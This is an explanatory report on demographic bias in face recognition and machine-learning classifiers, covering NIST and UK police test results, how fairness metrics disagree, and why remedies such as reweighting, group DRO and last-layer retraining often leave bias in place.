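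Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the usual gap in error rates between Asian and white faces. Every algorithm was tested on the same photographs, so the gap can't simply be a property of Asian faces. Developers in Asia probably trained on more of them, though NIST did not have the training data to check. *Review of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition* (Kotwal and Marcel, 2025) describes a similar result from 2011, when Western and East Asian algorithms each did better on the majority group of their own region.

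The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that the rates are tiny. It cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, 0.025% for Black men and 0.01% for white men. A rate of 0.1% may well be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but a search compares one picture with many. At these rates, comparing a Black woman's picture with those of 10,000 other people would produce about ten false matches, while a white man's would produce about one.

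Missed matches and false matches also have different consequences. Grother, quoted by NIST, called a missed match on a phone perhaps "merely an inconvenience", whereas a false match in a search puts somebody on a list for further scrutiny. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that NIST found more false positives for African American women when it searched 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But some algorithms did not have this problem, and the most equitable were also among the most accurate.

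NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, which now summarises such results, sets one threshold per algorithm so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, close to group A's rate at a threshold of 0.50. It then computes the false match rate for people from five regions, in five age groups and of two sexes. Each comparison pairs strangers of the same sex, age group and region. This is harder than comparing random pairs, since most random strangers differ in at least one of these and are easy to tell apart.

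The summary table dates from March 2025. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that new algorithms had taken the lead in NIST's one-to-one tests but that the differences between groups persisted.

### The UK police search

British police search the Police National Database with a matcher from the company Cognitec. The database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the matcher, *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* (2025).

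The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 from each of six groups. In 3,914 of the searches, the person was not in the database, so any candidate above the threshold was a false positive. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one:

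| Person searched for | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As in *Gender Shades*, looking at ethnicity alone would have hidden the worst result. At 0.80, the rate for Black people overall was 5.5%, but it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and the 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 5% or 15%. The rate for Black women is still clearly higher than the rate for Black men.

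These percentages depend on the size of the database. If the comparisons were independent and every false match came from the 30,000 images of Black women, 9.9% would mean one false match in about 290,000 comparisons. With 300,000 such images, about 65% of searches would return a false match at the same threshold. (The comparisons aren't quite independent, because some people appear in the custody images more than once.)

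At a threshold of 0.90, the matcher returned no false positives but missed more of the people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of the Asian people, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people. Compared with white people, Asian people therefore had more false positives at a lower threshold and fewer misses at a higher one, as if all their scores were shifted upwards.

We can check this by giving each group its own threshold, set so that the matcher finds about 99% of the people in that group. False positives then occur in 0.2% of searches for Asian people (threshold 0.85), 2.4% for white people (0.75) and 5.5% for Black people (0.80). So the shared threshold explains the disadvantage of Asian people in this test, but only part of the disadvantage of Black people, because the matcher also separates same-person scores from stranger scores less well for them.

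A false positive mostly affects the person whose custody photograph comes up, rather than the unknown person in the search picture. The laboratory estimated who would wrongly come up as the top candidate if the people searched for resembled those arrested in England and Wales, using a threshold of 0.70 and the same balanced database. Black women would be 9% of these false top candidates, compared with 1% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. Asian men would be 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

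The laboratory points out that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. If the searches covered equal numbers of people from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the false top candidates and white men 4%. The real database is also unbalanced, so these shares illustrate the effect rather than describe actual police searches.

### Language models as matchers

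Developers can also use vision-language models as matchers by asking them whether two faces belong to the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, March 2026) tested nine downloadable models by asking each for a score from 0 to 100, but dropped one because it gave only two distinct scores.

The evaluation used two benchmarks. IJB-C has an average of about 20 pictures or video frames per person in each comparison. RFW has far fewer, and its pairs are split equally among four ethnic groups. The main accuracy measure was the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, is the only one trained specifically on faces, and its rate was 5.1% on IJB-C and 29.5% on RFW, so none of these models comes close to a dedicated matcher.

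The disadvantaged group changed with the benchmark. On IJB-C, five of the eight remaining models had their highest error rate on white faces, while on RFW all eight had their highest error rate on African faces. This makes it hard to attribute a fixed bias to the models, and the benchmarks differ in their images as well as in the people shown.

The RFW results also show that a shared threshold widens the differences between groups. When each group had its own threshold, FaceLLM-8B's error rates ranged from 21% for Asian faces to 35% for African faces. With one threshold for everybody, its false match rates ranged from about 13% in the best group to about 60% in the worst, calculated from the gap and ratio that Öztürk and colleagues report. All nine models tested have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to much larger commercial models.

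### Why fairness metrics disagree

To compare systems, researchers often boil the groups' false match rates down to one number. Öztürk and colleagues used four:

- difference = highest rate − lowest rate
- ratio = highest rate ÷ lowest rate
- ratio to mean = highest rate ÷ geometric mean of all the rates
- Gini coefficient = sum of |rate of i − rate of j| over all ordered pairs of groups ÷ (2 × number of groups × sum of the rates)

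A difference of 0, a ratio of 1 and a Gini coefficient of 0 all mean perfect equality. But when the rates are unequal, the four can pick different winners. These are the results by ethnicity on IJB-C, at each model's equal-error threshold:

| Model | Equal error rate | Difference | Ratio | Ratio to mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | **0.020** | 1.53 | 1.33 | 0.092 |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 0.033 | 1.40 | **1.12** | 0.064 |
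| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 0.103 | **1.35** | 1.14 | **0.059** |

The figures in bold are the best of all eight models. False match rates range from roughly 4% to 6% for FaceLLM-8B and from roughly 29% to 40% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is fairer by ratio, but every group would be better off with FaceLLM-8B. A model that guesses at random treats all groups equally, and Ovis1.5, whose 49% error rate on RFW is close to chance, had the lowest Gini coefficient on that dataset.

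Ratios also become unreliable when errors are rare. As the threshold in the UK test rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points to 5.5, while the ratio grows from 4.4 to about 140. The lower of the two rates at 0.80 is only 0.04%, with a standard error just as large, so the ratio of 140 is close to meaningless. At 0.90 every false positive rate is zero, so any measure based on them would show no problem, although the matcher misses 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people.

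The choice of threshold can hide a disparity before anyone picks a metric. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (August 2026) follows an international standard that recommends one threshold for all groups. Many earlier papers gave each group the threshold that suited it best, which, the paper warns, makes a system look fairer than it is. Suppose group B's same-person scores in the invented example were also 0.05 higher. With thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.55 for group B, the two groups would have identical error rates. With 0.50 for both, group B would still get seven times as many false matches as group A.

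Researchers, including Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, have been comparing such measures for years. Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (October 2026) reports that the company Fime and academic partners found that no single metric reliably assesses demographic bias. Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* describes a comparison of 19 metrics under varied conditions, in which the right choice depended on the type of bias. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the international standard calls for each group's error rates and doesn't prescribe a single score. That seems sensible, since a police force worried about false accusations needs different numbers from an airport worried about queues.

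### The matcher or the photograph

NIST attributes the two kinds of error largely to different causes. False match rates differ between groups even with pristine portraits, because the algorithm's scores are shifted for one group relative to another. Missed matches depend strongly on the photograph. Underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin and a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short person all make two pictures of the same person look less alike. The kiosk cameras caused similar problems for face detectors, and a matcher cannot compare a face that the detector has missed.

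NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits, and missed matches by comparing ordinary airport photographs with good portraits. A gap between groups in false matches is therefore hard to attribute to the camera, while a gap in missed matches could come from the camera, the matcher or both.

Without a threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, so the UK photographs contained enough detail to identify almost everyone. Poor photography is therefore unlikely to explain most of the false positives. Three of the four kinds of picture had uncontrolled lighting, which may have contributed to the misses at a threshold of 0.90. Those misses were most common for Black men (17%). The published results by group combine all four kinds of picture. Separate results for the evenly lit custody-style pictures would show how much of the gap remains in good light.

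Bad photographs can also cause false matches. Kotwal and Marcel cite experiments in which underexposed and overexposed pictures both raised the false match rate, presumably because faces that have lost detail look more alike. A large difference in brightness between two pictures lowered their similarity score. In another study they describe, better image quality narrowed the gap between African American and white people. Better cameras can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but they can't correct a network that gives strangers similar vectors even in good portraits.

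## Why rebalancing and retraining often leave the bias in place

When bias comes from the training data, the obvious remedy is to change the data. If nearly all the blond people in a collection are women, a developer can add pictures of blond men, discard some of the other pictures, or give the pictures of blond men more weight in training. If that isn't enough, the developer can try to remove the sensitive attribute from the network's features, change the training objective, or repair part of the trained network. Most of these remedies reduce the bias on standard tests, but none reliably removes it.

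### Rebalancing and reweighting

Rebalancing changes how many examples of each group the program is trained on. Reweighting keeps the same examples but multiplies each one's loss by a weight, so giving a picture of a blond man a weight of 10 affects training about as much as including ten copies of it.

Rebalancing and retraining can help a great deal when the developer knows which groups matter. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on CelebA's hair-colour task, sampling all four combinations of gender and hair colour equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 83.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. But when they used the same method on a text task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, worst-group accuracy fell from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently because training put too much emphasis on the rarest group.

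Text is harder partly because thousands of words can correlate with a label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to correct all the common ones at once. They looked for weights that would make every word w predict every label y equally:

(total weight of examples with w and y) ÷ (total weight of examples with w) = 1 ÷ number of labels

They tested the same kind of sentence comparison, called inference, and the detection of duplicate questions. They avoided tasks like sentiment analysis, where a word such as "amazing" is legitimate evidence, so their findings apply to names in sentiment data only by analogy.

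The constraint can require extreme weights. In one inference dataset, 2,368 examples containing "nobody" had the label "contradiction" and only 13 had another label. With three labels, those 13 must receive two thirds of the total weight, so each has to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction example.

A computer search found weights that came closer to the constraint in three of four datasets, across about 3,800 to 4,400 words in each. (In the fourth, which had the least bias to begin with, the search made matters worse.) The table shows the average gap between a label's share among examples with a given word, or pair of adjacent words, and its share overall:

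| Dataset | Single words, before → after | Word pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI (inference) | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

Correcting the correlations between single words and labels strengthened those between word pairs and labels. Suppose, for example, that "nobody else" appears in 20 contradictions and 5 neutral examples, so it predicts "contradiction" 80% of the time. If the correction counts each neutral example 364 times, the neutral examples outweigh the contradictions by 1,820 to 20, and the phrase predicts "neutral" 99% of the time.

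Serrano and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on the reweighted data. For the 50 words most strongly tied to each label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples where the word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with a different one. Before reweighting, the models were more accurate on the usual labels in SNLI and QQP, with p-values of at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. After reweighting, they still were, with p-values of at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The evidence of bias disappeared only in QNLI, where it had been weak from the start. Small networks trained on no other text were biased in all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

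A p-value indicates how confident we can be that a gap exists, but not how wide it is, so these results don't show how much of the bias reweighting removed. They do show that the model still had a detectable bias after considerable balancing of the data. Serrano and colleagues suggest that variety matters as well as the word pairs. Giving thirteen sentences more weight doesn't make them more varied, and a network can memorise them, as the hair-colour network memorised blond men.

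Balancing a set of pictures has a similar problem, because a developer can balance only what someone has labelled. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to name objects in pictures of people from the COCO dataset and actions in pictures of people from the imSitu dataset. They then selected pictures so that each object or action appeared about equally often with men and with women. To measure the remaining bias, they trained a second network, an attacker, to guess the person's gender from either the labels alone or the first network's outputs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

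| Attacker's accuracy | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: from the true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% |
| Objects: from the network's outputs | 70.5% | 63.2% |
| Actions: from the true labels | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Actions: from the network's outputs | 76.9% | 74.8% |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but much less from the outputs, probably because of unlabelled features. If men and women cook equally often in the data but children often appear in cooking scenes, a network may learn to predict cooking when a child is present. Since children appear more often with women, it will then predict cooking too often in pictures of women.

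The comparison isn't quite even, because the attacker saw exact scores from the network but only yes-or-no labels from the data, and scores carry more information. But that was also true before balancing, and the excess over what the labels would explain did not shrink. Balancing also left only 6,156 of the 22,826 object pictures, and the network's F1 score fell from 53.8 to 42.9 out of 100.

### Swapping the group in each example

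Developers can add new sentences instead of reweighting the ones they have. Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training sentence, replaces the identity term with its counterpart and keeps the label. For example, if "My sister made me furious" is labelled as anger, the method adds "My brother made me furious" with the same label.

Suppose "sister" occurs in 300 angry tweets and 100 others, and "brother" in 100 of each. If we add a copy of each tweet with the two words swapped, each word occurs in 400 angry tweets and 200 others. Both words still occur mostly in angry tweets, but knowing which one a tweet contains no longer helps predict its label. Unlike giving existing tweets more weight, adding copies also gives the network sentences it hasn't seen.

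Counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps identity terms in training examples and keeps the original labels, changes only the terms on the developer's list. Changing "sister" to "brother" in "My sister's bridesmaids were late" leaves "bridesmaids", which a model can still associate with women. Dialect is even harder to swap because it involves grammar, spelling and vocabulary. Keeping the original labels also repeats any errors in them. If an annotator misread a friendly message as angry, its translation into another dialect will have the same wrong label, and the model may learn to misread messages from both groups.

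Editing text can also have side effects. Serrano and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Joshi and He in which training on counterfactually edited text made other spurious correlations worse. Those edits changed the correct label rather than a person's group, so the result is a reason for caution about a related method, not evidence against swapping names.

A picture has no word to replace, but an image generator can change a face. Zhang and colleagues used one to train smile classifiers without any gender labels, in four steps:

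1. They fitted two linear classifiers for smiling to the numbers from which the generator makes a face. Because smiling correlated with gender in the data, both classifiers picked up some gender, in different proportions.
2. They combined the two so that the smile cancelled out, which left a direction that changed gender and other correlated traits.
3. They moved each training picture along that direction by random amounts, both ways, and trained a network to give the two versions similar features.
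4. They fitted a classifier to those features.

They report fairer results on two face datasets without losing accuracy relative to the methods they compared. In the second step, a person or another model still has to check that the smile stays the same. Generators also have correlations of their own. For example, one added earrings when it changed an image of a dark-skinned man into one of a woman.

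### Removing the attribute from the features

If the attribute keeps getting in through features that nobody has labelled, a developer can try to remove every trace of it inside the network. In adversarial removal, a second network, the critic, tries to guess the attribute from the first network's features. The first network trains to do its task and to make the critic fail:

loss = task loss − λ × critic's loss

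The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. The two networks train in turn, and ideally the features stop revealing the attribute.

Wang and colleagues tried adversarial removal on the same objects and actions, using the unbalanced data. A newly trained attacker then predicted gender from the outputs with 64.9% accuracy for objects, down from 70.5%, and 62.7% for actions, down from 76.9%. F1 scores fell by only 1.2 points for objects and 2.3 for actions. Blacking out people's faces had barely helped (69.5% for objects), so much of the signal came from elsewhere in the picture. Adversarial removal was clearly the best of the methods they tried, but an attacker could still do better than chance.

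Work on word embeddings shows why bias removal tends to be incomplete. One popular method finds the direction from "she" to "he" and subtracts each neutral word's component along it, so that "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, point out that "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which have also lost their link to "she". They took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias in the original embedding and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict that bias from the altered vectors. It was right for 88.9% of the other 4,000 words, compared with 98.3% when it used the original vectors. For a second method, which trains the embedding to store gender in a single number that users can drop, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.7% for an ordinary embedding.

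These were the most strongly gendered words, so a typical word would carry less information about gender. Gonen and Goldberg also didn't test adversarial removal, though they expected the same result. Serrano and colleagues cite Elazar and Goldberg (2018), who found that traces of demographic attributes survived adversarial removal in text models.

Recoverable information does harm only when a classifier uses it, but a classifier trained to minimize average error will use it whenever that lowers the loss. A sentiment program built on a treated embedding can therefore relearn the association from its own labelled examples, through the neighbouring words. That may be why some of the gap between names remained in ConceptNet's treated embedding.

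### Training for the worst group

Another option is to leave the data and features alone and change what training tries to achieve. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over all models, the maximum over groups g of (mean loss in g)

The procedure keeps a weight for each group. After each step it multiplies a group's weight by e^(η × that group's loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The next step concentrates on the groups with the highest losses. Ordinary reweighting fixes the weights in advance by group size, which may not match how hard each group is to learn.

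When Sagawa and colleagues first used group DRO to train a large network until it fitted every training picture, the network classified only 41.1% of CelebA's worst group correctly, the same as with ordinary training. A network that makes no mistakes in training has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

Group DRO worked once the network was prevented from fitting every training example. With a strong penalty on large weights, its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. With early stopping, the figures were 88.3% and 25.0%. With the best settings for each method, group DRO reached 88.9%, compared with 83.3% for equal group weights. It also raised worst-group accuracy to 77.7% on the contradiction task, where equal group weights had failed.

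These gains don't mean that the network has stopped encoding gender. Seo and colleagues measured how much a network's features reveal about gender beyond what the hair colour already tells, on a scale where 0 means nothing. They also tried adding this measure to the loss as a penalty:

| Training for hair colour | Gender information in the features | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.435 | 53.2% |
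| Ordinary with penalty | 0.111 | 67.4% |
| Group DRO | 0.409 | 77.6% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 0.045 | 85.4% |

Group DRO greatly reduced the errors while removing hardly any of the information about the attribute from the features. The penalty removed most of that information but reduced the errors less. Error disparity and the attribute's presence in the features are evidently separate problems, so solving one may not solve the other. Worst-group accuracy for group DRO is also 11 points lower here than in Sagawa's experiment, so the network and settings matter a lot.

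### Retraining only the last layer

If the errors can fall while the features stay almost the same, most of the network may not have needed repair. The last layer of a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of the features. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network in the ordinary way, then replace only that layer, leaving the rest unchanged. They fit the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

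On CelebA's hair-colour task, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, about as high as group DRO's. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups defined by which identities a comment mentions. Worst-group accuracy on it rose from 55.6% to 70.1%.

Such a small change could not work unless the network had already learned the features that the task is about. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this directly with pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They varied how often bird and background matched in training, and then tested each network twice, once on ordinary pictures and once with the bird on plain grey:

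| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks recognised the birds almost equally well in all three cases, but those trained on biased data gave too much weight to the background when one was present. Similarly, the hair-colour network can apparently detect a man's blond hair, but his gender counts against the "blond" label, much as the attribute outweighed the task feature in the example with two clues.

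Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated a simplicity-bias experiment in which networks had seemed to ignore complex features altogether. They used pictures of cars and trucks with a digit above each vehicle. When the digit matched the vehicle in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the vehicle with nearly the best possible accuracy, so the network had learned the complex feature. The new layer failed only when the match was perfect, which is rare in real data.

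Retraining the last layer helps because of the balanced examples, not because of the retraining itself. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for the original training and for the retraining. Retraining substantially improved worst-group accuracy only when its data were better balanced than the original data.

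That matters for versions of the method that try to do without group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, give more weight to held-out examples that the first network got wrong, assuming that many of them belong to the conflicting group. If p is the probability the network gave to the right answer, the weight is proportional to e^(−γp). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains using group labels only to choose between models. Hill and colleagues conclude that such methods work by balancing the groups indirectly, and that they probably can't do better than retraining on truly balanced groups.

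### Can new data overwrite a pretrained bias?

Many developers start from a network that someone else has trained and fine-tune all of it on a small dataset of their own. The earlier training may have left a bias. For example, a network first trained to recognise gender was more biased in predicting some of CelebA's attributes. Wang and Russakovsky found that enough new data can erase this difference. The gender-trained network became no more biased than one with more neutral earlier training after fine-tuning on about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

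With less data, the composition matters more. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes, and a network fine-tuned on 1,024 such pictures wrongly saw bags on men far more often than on women. The researchers raised women's share in the fine-tuning data, either with different pictures or by reweighting the existing ones, and left the test data as they were. AUC is a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1:

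| Women's share in fine-tuning | Different pictures: AUC | Different pictures: gap in false positives | Reweighting: AUC | Reweighting: gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

This result is more hopeful than Serrano's, and the two are compatible. Using different pictures closed more of the gap than giving the old ones more weight, as one would expect if the problem with reweighted data is a lack of variety. This case also has only one known correlation to fix, instead of thousands.

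The experiments used one type of image network, ResNet50, and retrained all its layers. Wang and Russakovsky mention work by Salman and colleagues in which a pretrained bias survived fine-tuning on unbiased data. They think this probably happened because some layers stayed frozen. A developer who only prompts a large language model for sentiment labels doesn't fine-tune it, so applying this remedy would take extra work.

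### What the remedies cost

The most successful methods require labels that show which group each example belongs to. Group DRO needs these labels for every training example, and last-layer retraining needs them for every held-out example. Such labels are expensive and sometimes legally or ethically awkward to collect. They also help only with the groups they cover.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared several methods by the labels they need. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one network to find the difficult examples and a second that gives them more weight:

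| Method | Group labels | CelebA: worst group | CelebA: average | CivilComments: worst group | CivilComments: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 46.9% | 95.3% | 55.6% | 92.1% |
| JTT | to choose settings | 81.1% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | held-out examples | 88.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% | 87.2% |
| Group DRO | all examples | 88.9% | 92.9% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

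Every remedy lowers average accuracy, and some loss is unavoidable when the correlation also holds in the data people use the program on, as in the example with two clues. Sagawa's figures for CelebA imply, roughly, that 10,000 pictures include about 85 blond men and that group DRO classifies at least 35 more of them correctly. But total errors rise by 200, so group DRO makes about 240 more errors on everyone else. Accuracy figures can't settle whether that is a good exchange, because that depends on who should bear the errors. The exchange is more favourable if blond men are more common where the program is used.

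A gap can also close because the better-off group does worse. If accuracy is 95% for one group and 80% for another, a program that scores 78% for both has no gap but is worse for everyone. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow and colleagues, 2022) found that many fairness methods for image classifiers close the gap this way and lower accuracy even for the disadvantaged group. A measure of the gap alone would count this as an improvement. Worst-group accuracy reveals the problem because it rises only if the worst-off group does better. Sagawa and colleagues found a milder version when they added a correction that favours small groups. On the bird pictures, too large a correction improved accuracy for the small groups but lowered it for the large ones.

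Compressing a repaired model before it is used may undo the repair. To fit a network onto a phone, developers prune it, which means deleting the weights that seem to matter least, or store its weights less precisely. Hooker and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, found that compression hardly changed overall accuracy but caused disproportionately many errors on under-represented groups. A plausible reason is that a network handles rare examples with many small adjustments, which compression removes first. Hooker's networks had not undergone any of these remedies, so it is an inference that compression would undo one. This is easy to check by measuring worst-group accuracy again on the compressed model.

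### Which methods work best now

Newer methods have not clearly outperformed older ones where group labels are available. A comparison in *SAGE* (September 2026) reports accuracy on CelebA's worst group of 88.9% for group DRO, the best of all the methods compared, and 88.3% for last-layer retraining. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Last-layer retraining takes much less compute and needs fewer labels, so it is the sensible first choice for a developer who can label a balanced set of held-out examples.

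Results are far less dependable without any group labels. In the same comparison, JTT reaches 81.1% when its developers can use group labels to choose its settings and 40.6% when they can't, which is below ordinary training. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports that its method, which uses no group labels, beats both JTT and automatic feature reweighting on worst-group accuracy. That would be real progress if it holds up on other data. However, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier theoretical work shows task labels alone can't guarantee a fair model, so such methods also need some information or assumption about which features the model shouldn't use.

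The evidence also comes from a narrow set of tests. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods on ResNet-50 and BERT, using datasets including CelebA and CivilComments, as researchers did years earlier. Toxicity classification on CivilComments is the closest of these tasks to sentiment analysis, and the best methods in Kirichenko's table still misclassify about 30% of its worst group. None of these comparisons covers face detection or the large language models that many developers now use to score sentiment.

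## Why biased systems pass their tests and stay in use

Developers try the remedies for bias only after somebody has noticed it, and ordinary tests often fail to reveal it. Suppose a face detector fails for 24% of the people in a group that makes up 5% of its users, and for 0.3% of everyone else. These rates are close to the ones modelled for OpenCV's old cascade at the darkest and lightest ends of the skin-tone range. The overall failure rate is

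0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 0.3% = 1.2% + 0.285% ≈ 1.5%

If the buyer accepts any average failure rate below 2%, the detector passes, even though 5% of users experience 81% of the failures. A buyer who compared averages would prefer it to a detector that failed for 1.6% of users in every group.

A small trial may not show the problem. Forty typical users would include about two from the affected group, and the detector would have a 58% chance of finding both their faces. Testing that group directly makes the gap easy to find. With 30 people from the group, the tester should expect about seven failures, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 in 3,000.

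### Easy pictures and borrowed parts

A faulty face detector can pass a test that includes the right people if the test photographs are better than those it will process in use. The cascade that missed many faces in a kiosk's pictures found nearly all the same people in controlled portraits, so a supplier who tested it only on the portraits would have approved it.

Many products also contain a face detector that the company selling them did not write. A programmer takes it from a free library and tests whether the product as a whole works. The library's developers don't know where their detector will end up, and the customer may not know it is there. Each can assume that someone else has tested the detector on different groups of people.

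Records collected once a product is in use rarely help detect bias. A log may record that a camera needed three attempts to find a face, but not the skin tone of the person in front of it. Without that information, nobody can calculate failure rates by group, and complaints look like isolated problems with lighting or internet connections.

### What changed after an audit named companies

Outsiders can make measurements that a company hasn't made or published. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test on the three companies it had named, and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

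| Company | Named in 2018? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors overall, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini think publicity and competition contributed. Because *Gender Shades* named several rivals at once, a company that did nothing risked looking worse than the others. The companies also received the results about seven weeks before the press did, which gave them time to respond.

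The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have started with higher error rates and improved just as much. The named companies might have updated their programs anyway. Kairos had publicly responded to *Gender Shades*, so the audit may have influenced it even though it wasn't named. To isolate the effect of naming, an auditor would have to test many companies, name a random half of them and then test them all again.

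The improvement may also be narrower than it looks. The auditors had not given the companies the portraits, but the published paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the collection, as a team at IBM did. Good results on parliamentarians' portraits may not carry over to other pictures. The test also left out any face that a program failed to detect.

Even on similar portraits, the measured error rate depends on which answers are counted. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the auditors found. IBM counted only answers its classifier gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. A customer who uses all the answers will see an error rate closer to the auditors' figure.

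### Asking the people in the pictures

*Gender Shades* relied on other people's judgements of skin type and gender. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, instead asked participants to report their own age, pronouns and ancestry. Their benchmark, FHIBE, built at Sony AI, contains 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to this use of their pictures and received payment. The dataset also records details such as lighting, camera model and hairstyle.

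The makers of most earlier collections had copied pictures from the Web without contacting the people in them, so researchers guessed race and gender from appearance. Xiang and colleagues examined 27 earlier datasets and found any mention of consent in only four. Seven of the 27 had been withdrawn by their makers.

Asking people is expensive. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept about a third of them. It spent around $450,000 more on checks, legal services and a data platform. The total comes to about $74 for each picture in the benchmark, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

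The extra labels helped explain some familiar disparities. Face detectors were more accurate for people who use "she" than for people who use "he", as most earlier studies had found for women and men. For the detector RetinaFace, a lack of visible hair contributed to the gap. The men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to detect, while the women usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear. This supports the idea that detectors use the area around a face, although nobody tested it directly by changing the hair in a picture.

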